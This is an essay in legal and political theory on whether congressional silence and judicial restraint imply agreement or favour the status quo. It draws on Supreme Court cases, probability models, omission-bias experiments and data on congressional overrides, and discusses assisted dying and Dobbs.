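In 1922 the Supreme Court exempted professional baseball from antitrust law because it regarded the games as local rather than interstate commerce. By the time the Court decided *Flood v. Kuhn* in 1972, baseball was plainly an interstate business, and the Court had already applied antitrust law to boxing and football. It kept baseball's exemption anyway, citing the "positive inaction" of Congress. Members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on the subject between 1957 and 1965. None became law, and most would have widened the exemption.

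Eskridge offers other explanations. Some members may have disliked baseball's special treatment and voted to extend the exemption to other sports only out of fairness. Others may have voted to please team owners, knowing that the other chamber would stop the bill. The owners were few, rich and well organized, while most of the fans who overpaid for tickets didn't know the exemption was the reason, so Congress was hearing from only one side. Its refusal to extend the exemption is poor evidence that it approved of the existing one.

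The evidence of agreement was better in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). Since 1970 the Internal Revenue Service had denied tax exemptions to schools that discriminated by race. Members of Congress introduced at least thirteen bills to reverse this policy, and none got out of committee. Congress also passed a law in 1976 that denied exemptions to social clubs that discriminated by race, and its committee reports endorsed the policy on schools.

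But Congress acted when it passed that law, and without the law the inference from its silence would have been weak. Before 1970 the Service had taken the opposite view of such schools, and a bill to change that had failed in the 1960s, which by the same reasoning would mean that Congress had approved of the earlier policy too.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the justices reaffirmed an earlier ruling that allowed employers to adopt voluntary affirmative action. The majority noted in a footnote that Congress had not amended the statute and that nobody had proposed an amendment, and so assumed that the earlier ruling was correct. In *Flood*, the justices had treated dozens of failed bills as a sign of agreement. If courts can infer agreement both when bills fail and when nobody proposes one, it is hard to think of a congressional silence that they could not read as agreement.

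Justice Scalia, dissenting, called vindication by congressional inaction "a canard". He argued that instead of approving the ruling, members might be unable to agree on a change, unaware of the ruling, indifferent to it or too timid to act. Two years later, in *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union*, a majority quoted part of this passage with approval.

### What else silence can mean

Eskridge explains the appeal of reading silence as agreement with a household example. Wadlington sends Krattenmaker out for soupmeat, Krattenmaker returns with beef, and Wadlington says nothing. After a year of beef every week, Krattenmaker can safely conclude that she meant beef. But Wadlington is one person, and she only has to speak to correct Krattenmaker. Congress's membership changes every two years, and judges usually care what the members who passed the statute intended, not what their successors think.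 To correct a court, those successors must get a bill through both chambers and past the president.

Anyone who wants to read approval into a legislature's silence therefore has to rule out at least four other explanations:

- Legislators may not know about the ruling. In *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), the justices gave no weight to silence about an Agriculture Department reading of a milk law, partly because nobody had told Congress about it.
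- They may have a full agenda. Even a popular bill may get no time unless the president or party leaders consider it urgent.
- A majority may want to reverse the ruling but find itself blocked. In 1984 the Court narrowed a ban on sex discrimination in colleges that receive federal money. Few people defended the ruling, but a filibuster, other delays and a presidential veto meant that Congress needed four years to reverse it.
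- They may be indifferent, often because the people whom the ruling hurts are too scattered to put pressure on them.

Even a recorded vote can be misleading evidence of agreement. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the justices held that an 1866 civil rights law covers private discrimination. They cited the Senate's 1972 rejection of an amendment as evidence that Congress agreed, but did not mention that the amendment had failed on a 33–33 tie.

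### How far silence should move an estimate

Suppose a court decides that a state's law against "gambling houses" covers the poker player's kitchen, and the legislature does nothing. Before considering its silence, we think the legislature is equally likely to approve or disapprove of the ruling. A legislature that approves will nearly always stay silent, say 98 percent of the time. One that disapproves will often stay silent too, say 80 percent of the time, because of the obstacles to passing a law.

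If the legislature approved of half of 200 such rulings and disapproved of the other half, we would expect it to stay silent on 98 of the rulings it approved of and 80 of the others. Approval would then account for 98 of the 178 silences, or about 55 percent. That is only slightly above the 50 percent we started with, so silence is very weak evidence of approval.

The result changes if disapproving legislatures are more likely to act:

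| How often a disapproving legislature stays silent | Chance that a silent legislature approves |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent |
| 50 percent | 66 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent |
| 5 percent | 95 percent |

We therefore learn most by asking how likely the ruling's opponents were to act.

Stone would have said that six silent Congresses are stronger evidence of approval than one, but this is true only if the silences don't all have the same cause. If each silence were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of approval by 1.225 (0.98 ÷ 0.80), and after six the chance of approval would be about 77 percent. But one hostile committee chairman may have buried the bill every time, in which case the later silences add no evidence to the first.

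The law professor Daniel Farber (1988), in *Statutory Interpretation, Legislative Inaction, and Civil Rights*, also used probability, but to defend inferring approval from silence. He argued that silence makes approval more likely, however many other causes silence may have. In his example, one urn holds only white marbles and another holds half white and half black. A white marble from one of these urns probably came from the first.

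Eskridge responded with an example of three urns of marbles, in which a white marble means that Congress leaves a ruling alone. The approval urn holds four white marbles, the disapproval urn holds two white and two black, and the urn for ignorance or apathy holds 44 white and six black. Only four of the 50 white marbles come from the approval urn, so in this example Congress's silence reflects approval 8 percent of the time.

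Farber was right that drawing a white marble raised the chance of approval, but it rose only from 7 percent (4 of the 58 marbles were in the approval urn) to 8 percent, which is still low, as Eskridge argued. Eskridge's figure is low mostly because he assumes that Congress neither knows nor cares about most rulings. That assumption is plausible for an obscure tax case but much less plausible for the oath in *Girouard*, which members had argued about for a decade.

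### Silence that counts whatever it means

Some legal rules give silence an effect regardless of what the silent person thinks. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law, even if he opposes it. In contract law, a person who ignores an offer usually hasn't accepted it. But her silence can bind her if a statute or her relationship with the other party obliges her to reply.

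Eskridge thinks the acquiescence cases make more sense as a rule that once courts or officials have settled on a reading and people have relied on it, judges presume it is correct and leave Congress to change it. He reasons that people need continuity in the law to plan their affairs.

That can be a good reason to keep an old ruling, but it doesn't support the claim that Congress endorsed it, because failing to change a ruling under this rule doesn't mean Congress agreed with it. The rule is also designed to protect existing rulings. Eskridge worried that the justices gave too much weight to an interpretation's age and too little to whether it fitted the rest of the law.

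Eskridge nevertheless wanted the justices to keep *Runyon*. *Legislative Inaction and the Patterson Case*, a reply to the two professors, notes that both he and Farber relied heavily on Congress's refusal to overrule that decision. Eskridge had better evidence than the tied vote. Employers were well organized, had put their objections to Congress in 1972 and had lost. Soon after the ruling, Congress also assumed that the justices had read the 1866 act correctly when it passed a law to help people who sued under the act pay their lawyers.

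The current Supreme Court justices also want a reading to be settled before they attribute it to Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of them held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. Defenders of the tariffs relied on an appeals court's reading of an earlier statute whose wording Congress had reused. The majority replied that a single, expressly limited opinion from a specialized court hadn't settled what those words meant.

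Yet three of the six also found it telling that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. This inference from inaction has the same weakness. Earlier presidents may have thought the statute gave them no such power, but they may also not have wanted such tariffs, or may have preferred to use other statutes.

### What a refusal to hear a case means

Supreme Court justices have long objected when others read their silence as approval. In the late 1940s a Maryland court held Baltimore broadcasters in contempt for reports about a man in custody on a murder charge. According to Rothe's *Appeal and Error*, the state's highest court reversed the convictions on constitutional grounds, and Maryland asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. The Court refused in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950), and Frankfurter wrote an opinion explaining what the refusal meant.

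The Supreme Court's refusal to take a case meant only that fewer than four justices wanted to hear it. Some might have thought the petition came too late or the facts were unclear, while others might have wanted other courts to consider the question first. Over three recent terms the Court had decided 701 cases on their merits and turned away 3,554 petitions. Because the justices refused five out of six petitions, for many different reasons, one more refusal revealed very little about their views. Bickel's defense of declining to rule depends on such refusals revealing little.

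Many people misread the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case as agreement with the lower court. Justice Frankfurter complained in *Agoston v. Pennsylvania* (1950) that laymen weren't the only ones who made this mistake. When the justices refused to hear the appeal of Alger Hiss, a former State Department official convicted of perjury, many people assumed they had in effect affirmed his conviction.

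The Supreme Court's recent use of interim orders has made silence harder to interpret. The justices use these orders to decide, often with little explanation, whether a policy stays in force while a lawsuit continues. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), they let the president keep three members of a consumer safety commission out of office for the time being. They added that such orders don't settle the merits but should guide lower courts in similar cases. The 1950 rule that refusing to hear a case implies no view of its merits still stands, because judges normally have to consider who will probably win before granting an interim order, but not before refusing to hear a case.

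Refusals of emergency relief are harder to interpret. When the justices declined to block Texas's ban on most abortions in 2021, they said they had reached no conclusion about whether the ban was constitutional. But judges deciding whether to grant such relief usually consider whether the applicant is likely to win, so outsiders have some reason to read more into a refusal than into a denial of certiorari.

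### When objection is expected and cheap

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that people in a cooperative conversation expect a listener who rejects a claim to show it. A speaker may therefore take silence to mean that nobody rejects what she said, unless something else explains it. Jennifer Lackey argues in "The Duty to Object" (2020) that whether someone ought to speak up depends partly on her social status and on what other people do. If so, the silence of a junior person, or of someone whose colleague has already objected, is much weaker evidence of agreement.

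Suppose a manager tells her employees that a new schedule suits everyone, and nobody speaks. If they argue with her every week, their silence is good evidence that they accept the schedule, but it is hardly evidence if the last person who objected lost his job.

Silence from a person or an institution is evidence of agreement when whoever stays silent knows about the matter, cares about it, and could object easily and effectively. Others must also have reason to expect an objection from anyone who disagrees. The justices remove that expectation when they announce that refusing to hear a case is not a judgment on its merits. Congress can rarely object easily, because even a majority may struggle to pass a bill. Its silence is the strongest evidence of agreement when a ruling hurts a well-organized group that had a fair chance to get it reversed.

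Even then, legislators may not agree with the ruling itself. They may leave it alone because they think it is settled and not worth reopening. Stone would have kept the rule against Girouard for a similar reason, though he had never thought it was right.

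## Which status quo restraint protects

Chief Justice Stone's restraint in *Girouard* (1946) would have kept an old rule in force, but ten years earlier he had argued for restraint to save a new law. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), his colleagues struck down a New Deal program that paid farmers to plant less, and Stone reminded them in dissent that the only check on judges was "our own sense of self-restraint". Both times he wanted to uphold what he took to be Congress's decision.

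The claim that "restraint favors the status quo" does not distinguish the incumbent decision from the social status quo. Restraint protects the incumbent decision almost by definition, because that decision stands if the restrained body does nothing. Whether restraint also protects the social status quo depends on whether that decision preserved or changed it.

### Old laws and new ones

A court can defer or intervene, and the law before it can be old or new. All four combinations have occurred:

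| | Court defers | Court intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| New law | *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012): the health insurance reform of 2010 survives | *Lochner v. New York* (1905): the limit on bakers' hours falls, and the older arrangement returns |
| Old law | *DeBoer v. Snyder* (2014): four states keep their bans on same-sex marriage | *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015): the same bans fall |

Judges left the existing law in place in both *NFIB* and *DeBoer*, but only *DeBoer* also preserved a long-standing social arrangement. In *Lochner*, the justices restored the older arrangement by striking down a law. A law's age is only a rough guide to the age of the arrangement it protects, since many states wrote their marriage bans into their constitutions in the 2000s to protect a much older definition of marriage.

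Justice Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* is the classic example of deference to reform. He wrote that the majority relied on an economic theory that a large part of the country did not hold. He would have wanted to study the theory longer before deciding whether he agreed with it, but he thought his agreement had nothing to do with the right of a majority to turn its opinions into law. He would have struck down a statute only if any rational and fair person would have to admit that it violated fundamental principles. The Court divided five to four, so New York's ten-hour limit on bakers' workdays would have survived if one justice in the majority had accepted that test.

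Holmes's view largely prevailed from 1937, when the justices upheld the Wagner Act, which gave workers a legal right to organize and bargain collectively. Cato Unbound's *Why Judicial Restraint Best Protects Our Rights* uses laws of this kind, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, to defend judicial restraint on progressive grounds. It borrows the law professor Rebecca Zietlow's argument that minorities usually lose in legislatures and win there only after years of effort, so judges who overturn such a victory take away something minorities may not be able to win again.

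The essay's list is selective. The army's removal of Japanese Americans was also a new policy when the justices deferred to it, and it harmed the people it removed. These cases show that deference can protect change, good or bad.

In *NFIB*, Chief Justice Roberts had to decide whether Congress could require most people to buy health insurance or pay a penalty. He thought the law read most naturally as a command to buy insurance, which Congress had no power to give. But he treated the penalty as a tax because that reading was possible and would save the law, and his vote made a majority of five. His deference had limits, since the same ruling let states refuse the act's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Part of the old arrangement therefore survived.

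### The refusals of 6 October 2014

Judges can also let a social change go ahead by declining to rule. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that denied benefits to married same-sex couples, but it didn't say whether states had to let such couples marry. Lower courts relied on the ruling to conclude that states did. By the end of summer 2014, three federal appeals courts had ruled against bans on same-sex marriage in Utah, Oklahoma, Virginia, Indiana and Wisconsin. Officials still enforced the bans, because judges had paused those rulings until the Supreme Court could consider them.

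The Court received seven petitions, three of them from Virginia, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Denies Review In Same-Sex Marriage Cases From 5 States* (2014). Nearly everyone expected the justices to accept at least one. SCOTUSblog's *Many more same-sex marriages soon, but where?* noted that both sides had asked for review in all seven cases, and that such requests almost never fail. The justices had also blocked rulings against state bans three times that year.

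On 6 October the justices refused all seven petitions in one-line orders, without reasons or recorded dissents. Vladeck (2024) recounts in *100. Same-Sex Marriage and the 2014 Long Conference* that by that afternoon clerks in Oklahoma, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin were issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, and that clerks in Indiana began the next morning. The three appeals courts' rulings also bound federal trial judges in Colorado, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wyoming, and same-sex couples could marry in all six by 20 November.

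Another appeals court ruled against the bans on 7 October, and the justices then declined to pause rulings against Idaho and Florida. By early January same-sex marriage had become legal in six more states, and in February Alabama became the eighteenth since the refusals. *Obergefell* later legalized it in only thirteen more. Vladeck credits the Supreme Court with legalizing same-sex marriage in all eighteen. That slightly overstates the Court's role, since lower-court judges had struck down the bans, but the justices could have stopped those judges, as they had done before.

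The refusals had this effect because voters and legislators had made the bans, but the appeals courts had since struck them down, and those rulings took effect once the justices declined to review them. If the justices had taken the cases, the pauses on those rulings would probably have continued until *Obergefell* in June 2015, more than eight months later. If they had taken the cases and then deferred to the states, the bans would have survived. Refusing a case and deferring to a legislature are both forms of restraint, but here they would have had opposite results for the same couples.

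Nobody outside the Court knows exactly why the justices refused to hear the cases. Liptak (2014), in *Supremes Deny Cert. to Five "Same-Sex Marriage" Cases*, reported that Justice Ginsburg saw no urgency while the appeals courts agreed with one another, and that she often advised moving slowly. Yet four votes are enough to accept a case, and four justices dissented in *Obergefell*, so at least one of the dissenters must have voted to let stand rulings he would later reject. Vladeck infers that it was almost certainly Chief Justice Roberts.

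SCOTUSblog suggested that justices who favored the bans may have held back for a less modest reason, because they feared losing if the Court ruled. That still counts as restraint if restraint means holding back for any reason other than the merits.

In *DeBoer*, on 6 November 2014, appeals court judge Jeffrey Sutton considered whether the refusals signaled that a right to same-sex marriage was inevitable, and answered "Maybe; maybe not". He upheld the bans in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The appeals courts were now divided, and in January 2015 the justices agreed to decide the question.

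### What judges mean by preserving the status quo

Three weeks later the justices refused to pause a ruling against Alabama's ban. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Statement of Attorney General Luther Strange* (2015) includes Justice Thomas's dissent, in which he complained that his colleagues had made no effort to preserve the status quo. He meant Alabama's law before a federal judge struck it down, but his colleagues had preserved the situation her ruling created.

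Courts can't avoid this ambiguity, because some of their orders are officially meant to preserve the status quo. Judges issue preliminary injunctions, early orders that require or forbid an action, to preserve the status quo while a case proceeds (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They may also issue a stay, which pauses a government action or another court's order.

The U.S. Supreme Court justices debated the meaning of "status quo" in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024). In 2023 Idaho banned certain treatments for transgender minors, including puberty blockers and surgery. Two minors and their parents sued. On 26 December, six days before the law would have taken effect, a federal trial judge blocked the entire law statewide, and an appeals court declined to pause that order. The Supreme Court then let Idaho enforce the law, but the state still could not stop the two minors from getting the treatments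 they wanted.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with this result but doubted that "preserve the status quo" could work as a general rule. He listed four things it might mean, and they point in different directions in Idaho:

| The status quo is the situation ... | Result in Idaho |
|---|---|
| before the legislature passed the law | Doctors may provide the treatments |
| after the law passed, before any court order | The ban takes effect on 1 January |
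| after the trial judge's order | The ban stays blocked |
| after the appeals court's ruling | The ban stays blocked |

Kavanaugh thought all four meanings were defensible but none was right for every case. Always restoring the situation before a new law would block some plainly valid laws for years, and always leaving new laws in force would let officials enforce some plainly invalid ones for just as long. This is the problem of baselines that Sunstein identified. Rather than assume that one starting point is neutral, Kavanaugh preferred to ask which side would probably win on the merits. He also observed that the justices have to grant or deny every emergency application, so even judges who want to hold back have to choose.

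Justices on both sides in *Labrador* appealed to restraint. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought the Supreme Court should usually stay out of cases that lower courts were still considering. Justice Gorsuch thought trial judges should be the ones to hold back, and replied that letting one of them suspend a state's law for years was hardly restrained. Jackson's approach would have kept the treatments available to everyone in Idaho, while Gorsuch's allowed most of the state's new ban to take effect.

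The argument grew sharper in 2025, when the Trump administration repeatedly asked the justices to pause orders against its policies. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* (2025) describes one case, *McMahon v. New York*. The administration had dismissed nearly 2,000 of the Department of Education's roughly 4,133 employees, and a trial judge ordered it to take them back. In July the justices paused that order. The pause disrupted the status quo if that term means the department before the dismissals, but restored it if the term means the department just before the judge stepped in.

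Justice Kagan wrote in September 2025 that the Court should give emergency relief "sparingly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kagan Steps Up Criticism of Emergency Rulings in Trump Cases* (2025). When lower courts have blocked a new policy, following her advice tends to preserve the older arrangement. But intervening can also preserve it. In 2016 the justices voted five to four to halt President Obama's Clean Power Plan (McConnell, *The Supreme Court's Not-So-Sinister 'Shadow Docket'*, 2026), which kept new limits on power plants from taking effect.

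In March 2026 Justices Jackson and Kavanaugh argued about this in public. According to the ABA Journal, Kavanaugh said the Court had also let several of President Biden's policies go forward, including access to the abortion drug mifepristone and military vaccine mandates. Jackson answered that Biden's victories had largely upheld the legal status quo, whereas Trump's had allowed new policies to begin.

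Her distinction fits mifepristone, which regulators had approved in 2000. It fits the vaccine mandate badly, because that policy dated only from 2021. In 2023 the justices had also let the Biden administration enforce a new rule on "ghost guns", firearms that people assemble from kits or parts. Jackson may still be right about most of the cases. Finding out whether individual justices treat presidents of both parties alike would require examining their voting records.

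Kavanaugh's own test doesn't always settle the matter either. In August 2025 the justices refused a request from NetChoice, a technology trade group, to stop Mississippi from enforcing a new social media law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Matters On The Shadow Docket?* (2025) points out that Kavanaugh expected the group to win eventually but still voted against it, because it had not shown that the balance of harms favored blocking the law. So a new law that he thought was probably unconstitutional stayed in force, which is one of the outcomes he had warned about in *Labrador*.

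### Preferring inaction or preferring what exists

Psychologists have faced a similar confusion in explaining why people leave things as they are. People may like the existing state or just dislike acting, and the two motives are hard to tell apart because keeping the existing state usually takes no action. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them by inventing situations that would change unless somebody acted.

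Twenty students read five sets of stories and ranked how bad the people in them would feel. In one set, an investment manager asks Frank whether he objects to switching his shares from one company to another. Frank doesn't object, and he ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept his shares. Henry gets a similar offer, objects, keeps his shares and also misses out on $1,200. Fourteen of the students mostly thought that a person who acted to keep things the same would feel worse than one who passively accepted a change, and four mostly thought the opposite.

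The second experiment tested choices instead of regret. Fifty participants adjusted pairs of options, such as two student loan plans or two insurance policies, to be about equally attractive, and then compared them. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the current one and, separately, which one the participants would get if they did nothing. Some participants switched their choice when only the do-nothing option changed, and on average 72 percent of those switches favored inaction. When only the current option changed, 51 percent of the switches favored keeping it, about what we would expect from chance.

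A third experiment set the two preferences against each other. Ritov and Baron told 25 participants that a current arrangement would change unless they objected. Participants let the change happen 27 percent of the time when it would replace an option they had preferred, but blocked it only 10 percent of the time when it would bring them the option they had preferred.

Some preference for the existing state remained when participants had to press a key for either option, which made doing nothing impossible. In that case, 62 percent of the relevant switches favored the current option. Participants had no time to grow attached to an imaginary loan plan, as people do to a real job or a marriage law. Results from small groups of campus volunteers also don't show how much a preference for inaction affects judges, who have professional reasons for holding back. Researchers have since looked for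 the same preference in AI systems.

The experiments suggest that judges who share this bias would tend to leave the most recent decision alone, even when that decision was about to change society, as the appeals courts' same-sex marriage rulings were in 2014. Ritov and Baron thought the neutral remedy was to require a decision either way. They worried that sunset laws, which make rules expire unless somebody renews them, might tilt too far against existing rules.

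### How often the incumbent decision is an old one

Critics can accept all these examples and still argue that restraint favors the status quo on average. Legislatures change only a few laws each year, so most of the laws a deferential court might uphold are old. If most of those laws maintain old arrangements, deference will usually protect the social status quo, even though it sometimes protects a reform.

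This is the critics' best reply, but deference matters only for laws that people challenge in court. Suppose a state has 2,000 old statutes and 40 new ones. If opponents challenge one in twenty of each, judges will hear 100 cases about old laws and two about new ones, and deference will overwhelmingly protect old laws. But new laws upset people's plans and often have organized opponents. If opponents challenge half of the new laws and one in a hundred of the old ones, judges will hear twenty cases of each kind, and deference will protect as many new laws as old ones.

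Even that count is crude, because one health insurance reform can change more lives than dozens of minor statutes. The status quo may also include past reforms. Judges who uphold the Wagner Act today protect an existing arrangement, but upholding it in 1937 protected a change.

The mix of cases also varies with politics. *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint* describes how liberals and conservatives have exchanged positions on restraint twice in little more than a century. A party that has just come to power wants to pass new laws, but its opponents appointed most of the judges, so it favors restraint. Once it has appointed judges of its own, it sees more use for judicial review. When Franklin Roosevelt took office, judges appointed by Republicans dominated the federal courts, and restraint would have helped his reforms. The article adds that justices largely choose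 their own cases, so the number of old and new laws they uphold partly reflects which cases they wanted to hear.

The critics' reply is therefore plausible for a court that mostly hears challenges to old laws, but weak for one reviewing a new majority's reforms. The accurate version of the direction claim is that restraint favors whatever decision another body made last, and favors the social status quo only as far as that decision preserves it. A critic who accuses judges of protecting the status quo needs to identify the decision they left standing and show what it kept the same.

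## Whether a decision handed back is then made by anyone

Restraint leaves the latest decision in force, but others may still be able to change it. Judges who uphold a law, or decline to rule on it, often say they have returned the question to legislators or voters. If that is true, much of the responsibility for the law passes to the people who could have changed it and didn't.

The defense fails if nobody can take up the question. A decision is really handed back only if the other body can act on it and the people affected have a voice in what that body does. The body must also not be the source of the complaint. That condition needs a narrow reading, because a legislature is the source of every statute that people challenge in court. A legislature that bans poker at home can still reconsider the ban fairly, since players can vote against its members. If it takes away the players' right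 to vote, it can't fairly reconsider that decision, because the people most likely to object can no longer vote. Waldron's case for letting legislatures decide likewise assumes that elections work properly.

Legislators can make a decision that has been handed back to them without passing a new law. If they debate the poker ban and keep it, they have decided the question, which they haven't done if the ban remains only because they can't pass anything.

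### Deadlock on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose we score possible poker laws from 0 (a complete ban) to 10 (no rules). The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side of her as on the other, wants 6. The governor, who can veto any bill without being overridden, wants 4. Each prefers whichever law is closer to their own choice.

If the law is at 5, nobody can move it. The governor would veto a bill for 5.5, and the legislature would defeat a bill for 4.5. If the law is at 1, both want a higher number. The legislature can pass 6 and the governor will sign, because he wants 4, which is closer to 6 than to 1.

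| Law in force | What the legislature and governor do |
|---|---|
| 1 | They move it to 6 |
| 3 | They move it almost to 5, the most the governor will accept |
| 5 | Nothing |
| 9 | They move it to 6 |

Judges who uphold a law therefore return the question to people who will answer it if the law is at 1 or 9, but can't if it is at 5. A legislature and a governor who both wanted 5 may have passed the law thirty years ago, and it now survives although neither of their successors would choose it.

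If judges interpret the law in a way that moves it from 1 to 5, the same deadlock keeps the legislature and the governor from undoing the ruling. Whether a judge intervenes or defers, she can't assume that legislators will correct a bad result, so deadlock raises the stakes of both choices without showing which one is right.

The stuck range grows as the two sides move apart. It covers a fifth of the scale with the legislator at 6 and the governor at 4, and would cover three-fifths if they moved to 8 and 2. Congress has more obstacles than this imaginary legislature, including the need for 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills.

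Some evidence supports the model. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, reports that Congress was more likely to reverse a ruling the further the ruling was from the views of the legislators whose votes were pivotal.

### How often Congress answers the Supreme Court

Rulings on statutes should be the easiest for legislators to correct, because Congress can reverse them with an ordinary law, while amending the Constitution is very difficult. The justices use this as a reason to keep old readings of statutes in force. In a 2015 patent case, they wrote that "Congress can correct any mistake it sees."

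Congress now overrides the Supreme Court's statutory rulings far less often than it did. In SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight*, the law professor Richard Hasen reported about twelve overrides per two-year congressional term between 1975 and 1990, and 2.8 per term between 2001 and 2012. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, argued that polarization was shifting power from Congress to the Court, whether or not the justices wanted it.

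Hasen looked for overrides in congressional committee reports, which became less informative after 1990. In *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, Christiansen and Eskridge (2014) also searched a legal database for rulings that later documents described as superseded. They found 286 overrides of 275 rulings. Congress overrode 86 rulings between 1991 and 1999, more than twenty per two-year term, so the decline began later than Hasen thought. The decline was steep, but every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three rulings.

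The later date matters because Congress overrode more rulings in the 1990s than in the 1980s despite being more polarized, so polarization alone can't explain the pattern. *The Conscious Congress* (Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, 2015) attributes much of it to a shift in Congress's priorities from statutes that courts interpret constantly to subjects such as national security and entitlement reform, where courts matter less. On that account, legislators who could have acted were often busy with other work.

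SCOTUSblog reported that Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover as interest groups and agencies pressed Congress to update old laws. But according to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), Congress has not passed a law directly in response to a Supreme Court ruling since 2009, when it made it easier for workers to sue over unequal pay. That is a stricter test than Christiansen and Eskridge used, and they counted one override in a 2010 banking law. Still, Roll Call also describes bipartisan groups that have tried for nearly a decade, without success, to change the Court's rulings on what inventors can patent.

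Congress may override few rulings because it is content with most of them, so a low number of overrides doesn't prove deadlock. Even when Congress overrode rulings more often, it overrode only a small share. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* puts the usual rate for statutory rulings below 10 percent. It also reports a count in which Congress answered 12 of the 41 rulings (29 percent) in which the Rehnquist Court struck down federal laws. The higher rate is surprising because constitutional rulings are supposed to be harder to answer. One possible reason is that a law the Court has just struck down often still has a majority ready to pass a modified version, while supporters of a change that has never passed must first build a majority.

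Some groups get little from Congress even when it is active. Christiansen and Eskridge found very few overrides that helped poor people or prisoners, and many that helped businesses, state governments and prosecutors. The federal government took a noticeable part in 70 percent of the 275 cases they studied, and Congress adopted its view in three-quarters of those. But women and racial minorities did better in Congress than in court, so returning a question to legislators doesn't always hurt groups that judges might want to protect.

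Judges also have to learn of Congress's answer. *Communication Breakdown* (2020), an article in Judicature, describes a study that tracked how often courts cited Supreme Court precedents before and after the Court overruled them or Congress overrode them. Lower courts soon stopped relying on the overruled precedents but still cited most of the overridden ones as controlling law ten years later, partly because legal databases were slow to flag the change. For example, after Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008, some judges kept applying the old one.

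Christiansen and Eskridge predicted that when Congress left a question alone, the president and federal agencies would answer it by reinterpreting old statutes, with the Supreme Court's consent. But in 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, which made such reinterpretation much harder. The legal writer Duncan Hosie, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Supreme Court Broke Congress* (2026), argues that by dismantling laws the Court has also made Congress less able to legislate at all. If he is right, the justices have made Congress less able to decide the questions they return to it.

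### Assisted dying after Glucksberg

States have often been more likely than Congress to make the decisions that courts hand back. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* and a companion case from New York, the Supreme Court held in 1997 that states may forbid doctors to help patients die. Oregon's voters had already approved a law allowing it, with 51 percent in favor, and the law took effect that October after a long court fight. No other state followed until 2008, when Washington's voters approved a similar law.

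By September 2026, thirteen states and the District of Columbia allowed medical aid in dying, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on expanded medical aid-in-dying laws*. About a third of Americans live in those states. Twelve of the states acted through legislators or voters. In the other, Montana, the state supreme court held in 2009 that an existing statute protects doctors who prescribe the drugs, according to CNN's *Medical Aid in Dying Fast Facts* (2026). Montana's legislators could have reversed that reading with an ordinary law, but bills to do so have failed, much as the model would predict for a ruling inside the stuck range.

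By most standards, this did return the decision to legislatures. They could act, and several did. Doctors, churches, disability organizations and patients all lobbied them. Legislators also wrote rules that judges announcing a constitutional right could hardly have written. CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y.* reports that before New York's governor signed the state's aid-in-dying law, she and the legislature agreed on changes including a five-day wait, a mental health evaluation and a recording of the patient's request.

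Terminally ill patients can campaign for a change in the law, but they have little time to do so. The New York patients who brought the companion case had died before the justices ruled. The state's legislators first considered an aid-in-dying bill in 2016 and passed one in 2025. It took effect in August 2026, twenty-nine years after the ruling. HealthDay's *By September, Nearly a Third of Americans Will Live in States With Legal Aid in Dying* (2026) describes Jules Netherland, who has incurable breast cancer and feared that she would die while still lobbying for the bill.

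But healthy people also have reason to care about these laws, because they may one day be dying or watch a relative die. The New York bill's sponsor, for example, had lost a sister to ovarian cancer. This wider concern makes patients' interests harder for legislators to ignore than those of a small group that most voters never expect to join.

Returning the question of assisted dying to the states hasn't led every state to decide it. At least fifteen other states considered bills in 2026, and most of them stalled. Some legislators voted against the bills or had good reasons to wait, while others never got to vote. A list of states without such laws doesn't distinguish legislatures that rejected assisted dying from those that didn't get to it.

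### Abortion after Dobbs

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973. The majority said it was returning the issue to the people's elected representatives. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Constitution is "neither pro-life nor pro-choice" and that the Court should be neutral too.

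The three dissenters replied that the Court was taking sides against women who wanted to use the right and for states that wanted to stop them. They asked whether Kavanaugh would call it neutral to let New York and California ban as many guns as they wanted. The example was pointed because a day earlier he had voted to strike down New York's limits on carrying guns in public.

Kavanaugh could answer that the Constitution mentions a right to bear arms and doesn't mention abortion. That is a serious reply, but it makes his neutrality depend on his reading of the Constitution. Someone who thinks the Constitution protects abortion will think that handing the decision back takes away a right. Kavanaugh also used the Constitution's text, as he understood it, as his baseline, while the dissenters started from the right that women had held for almost fifty years.

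For the same reason, *Dobbs* is a poor example of restraint. The majority deferred to Mississippi's legislature, but only after deciding on the merits that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. Chief Justice Roberts came closer to minimalism, since he would have upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks without deciding whether to eliminate the right altogether.

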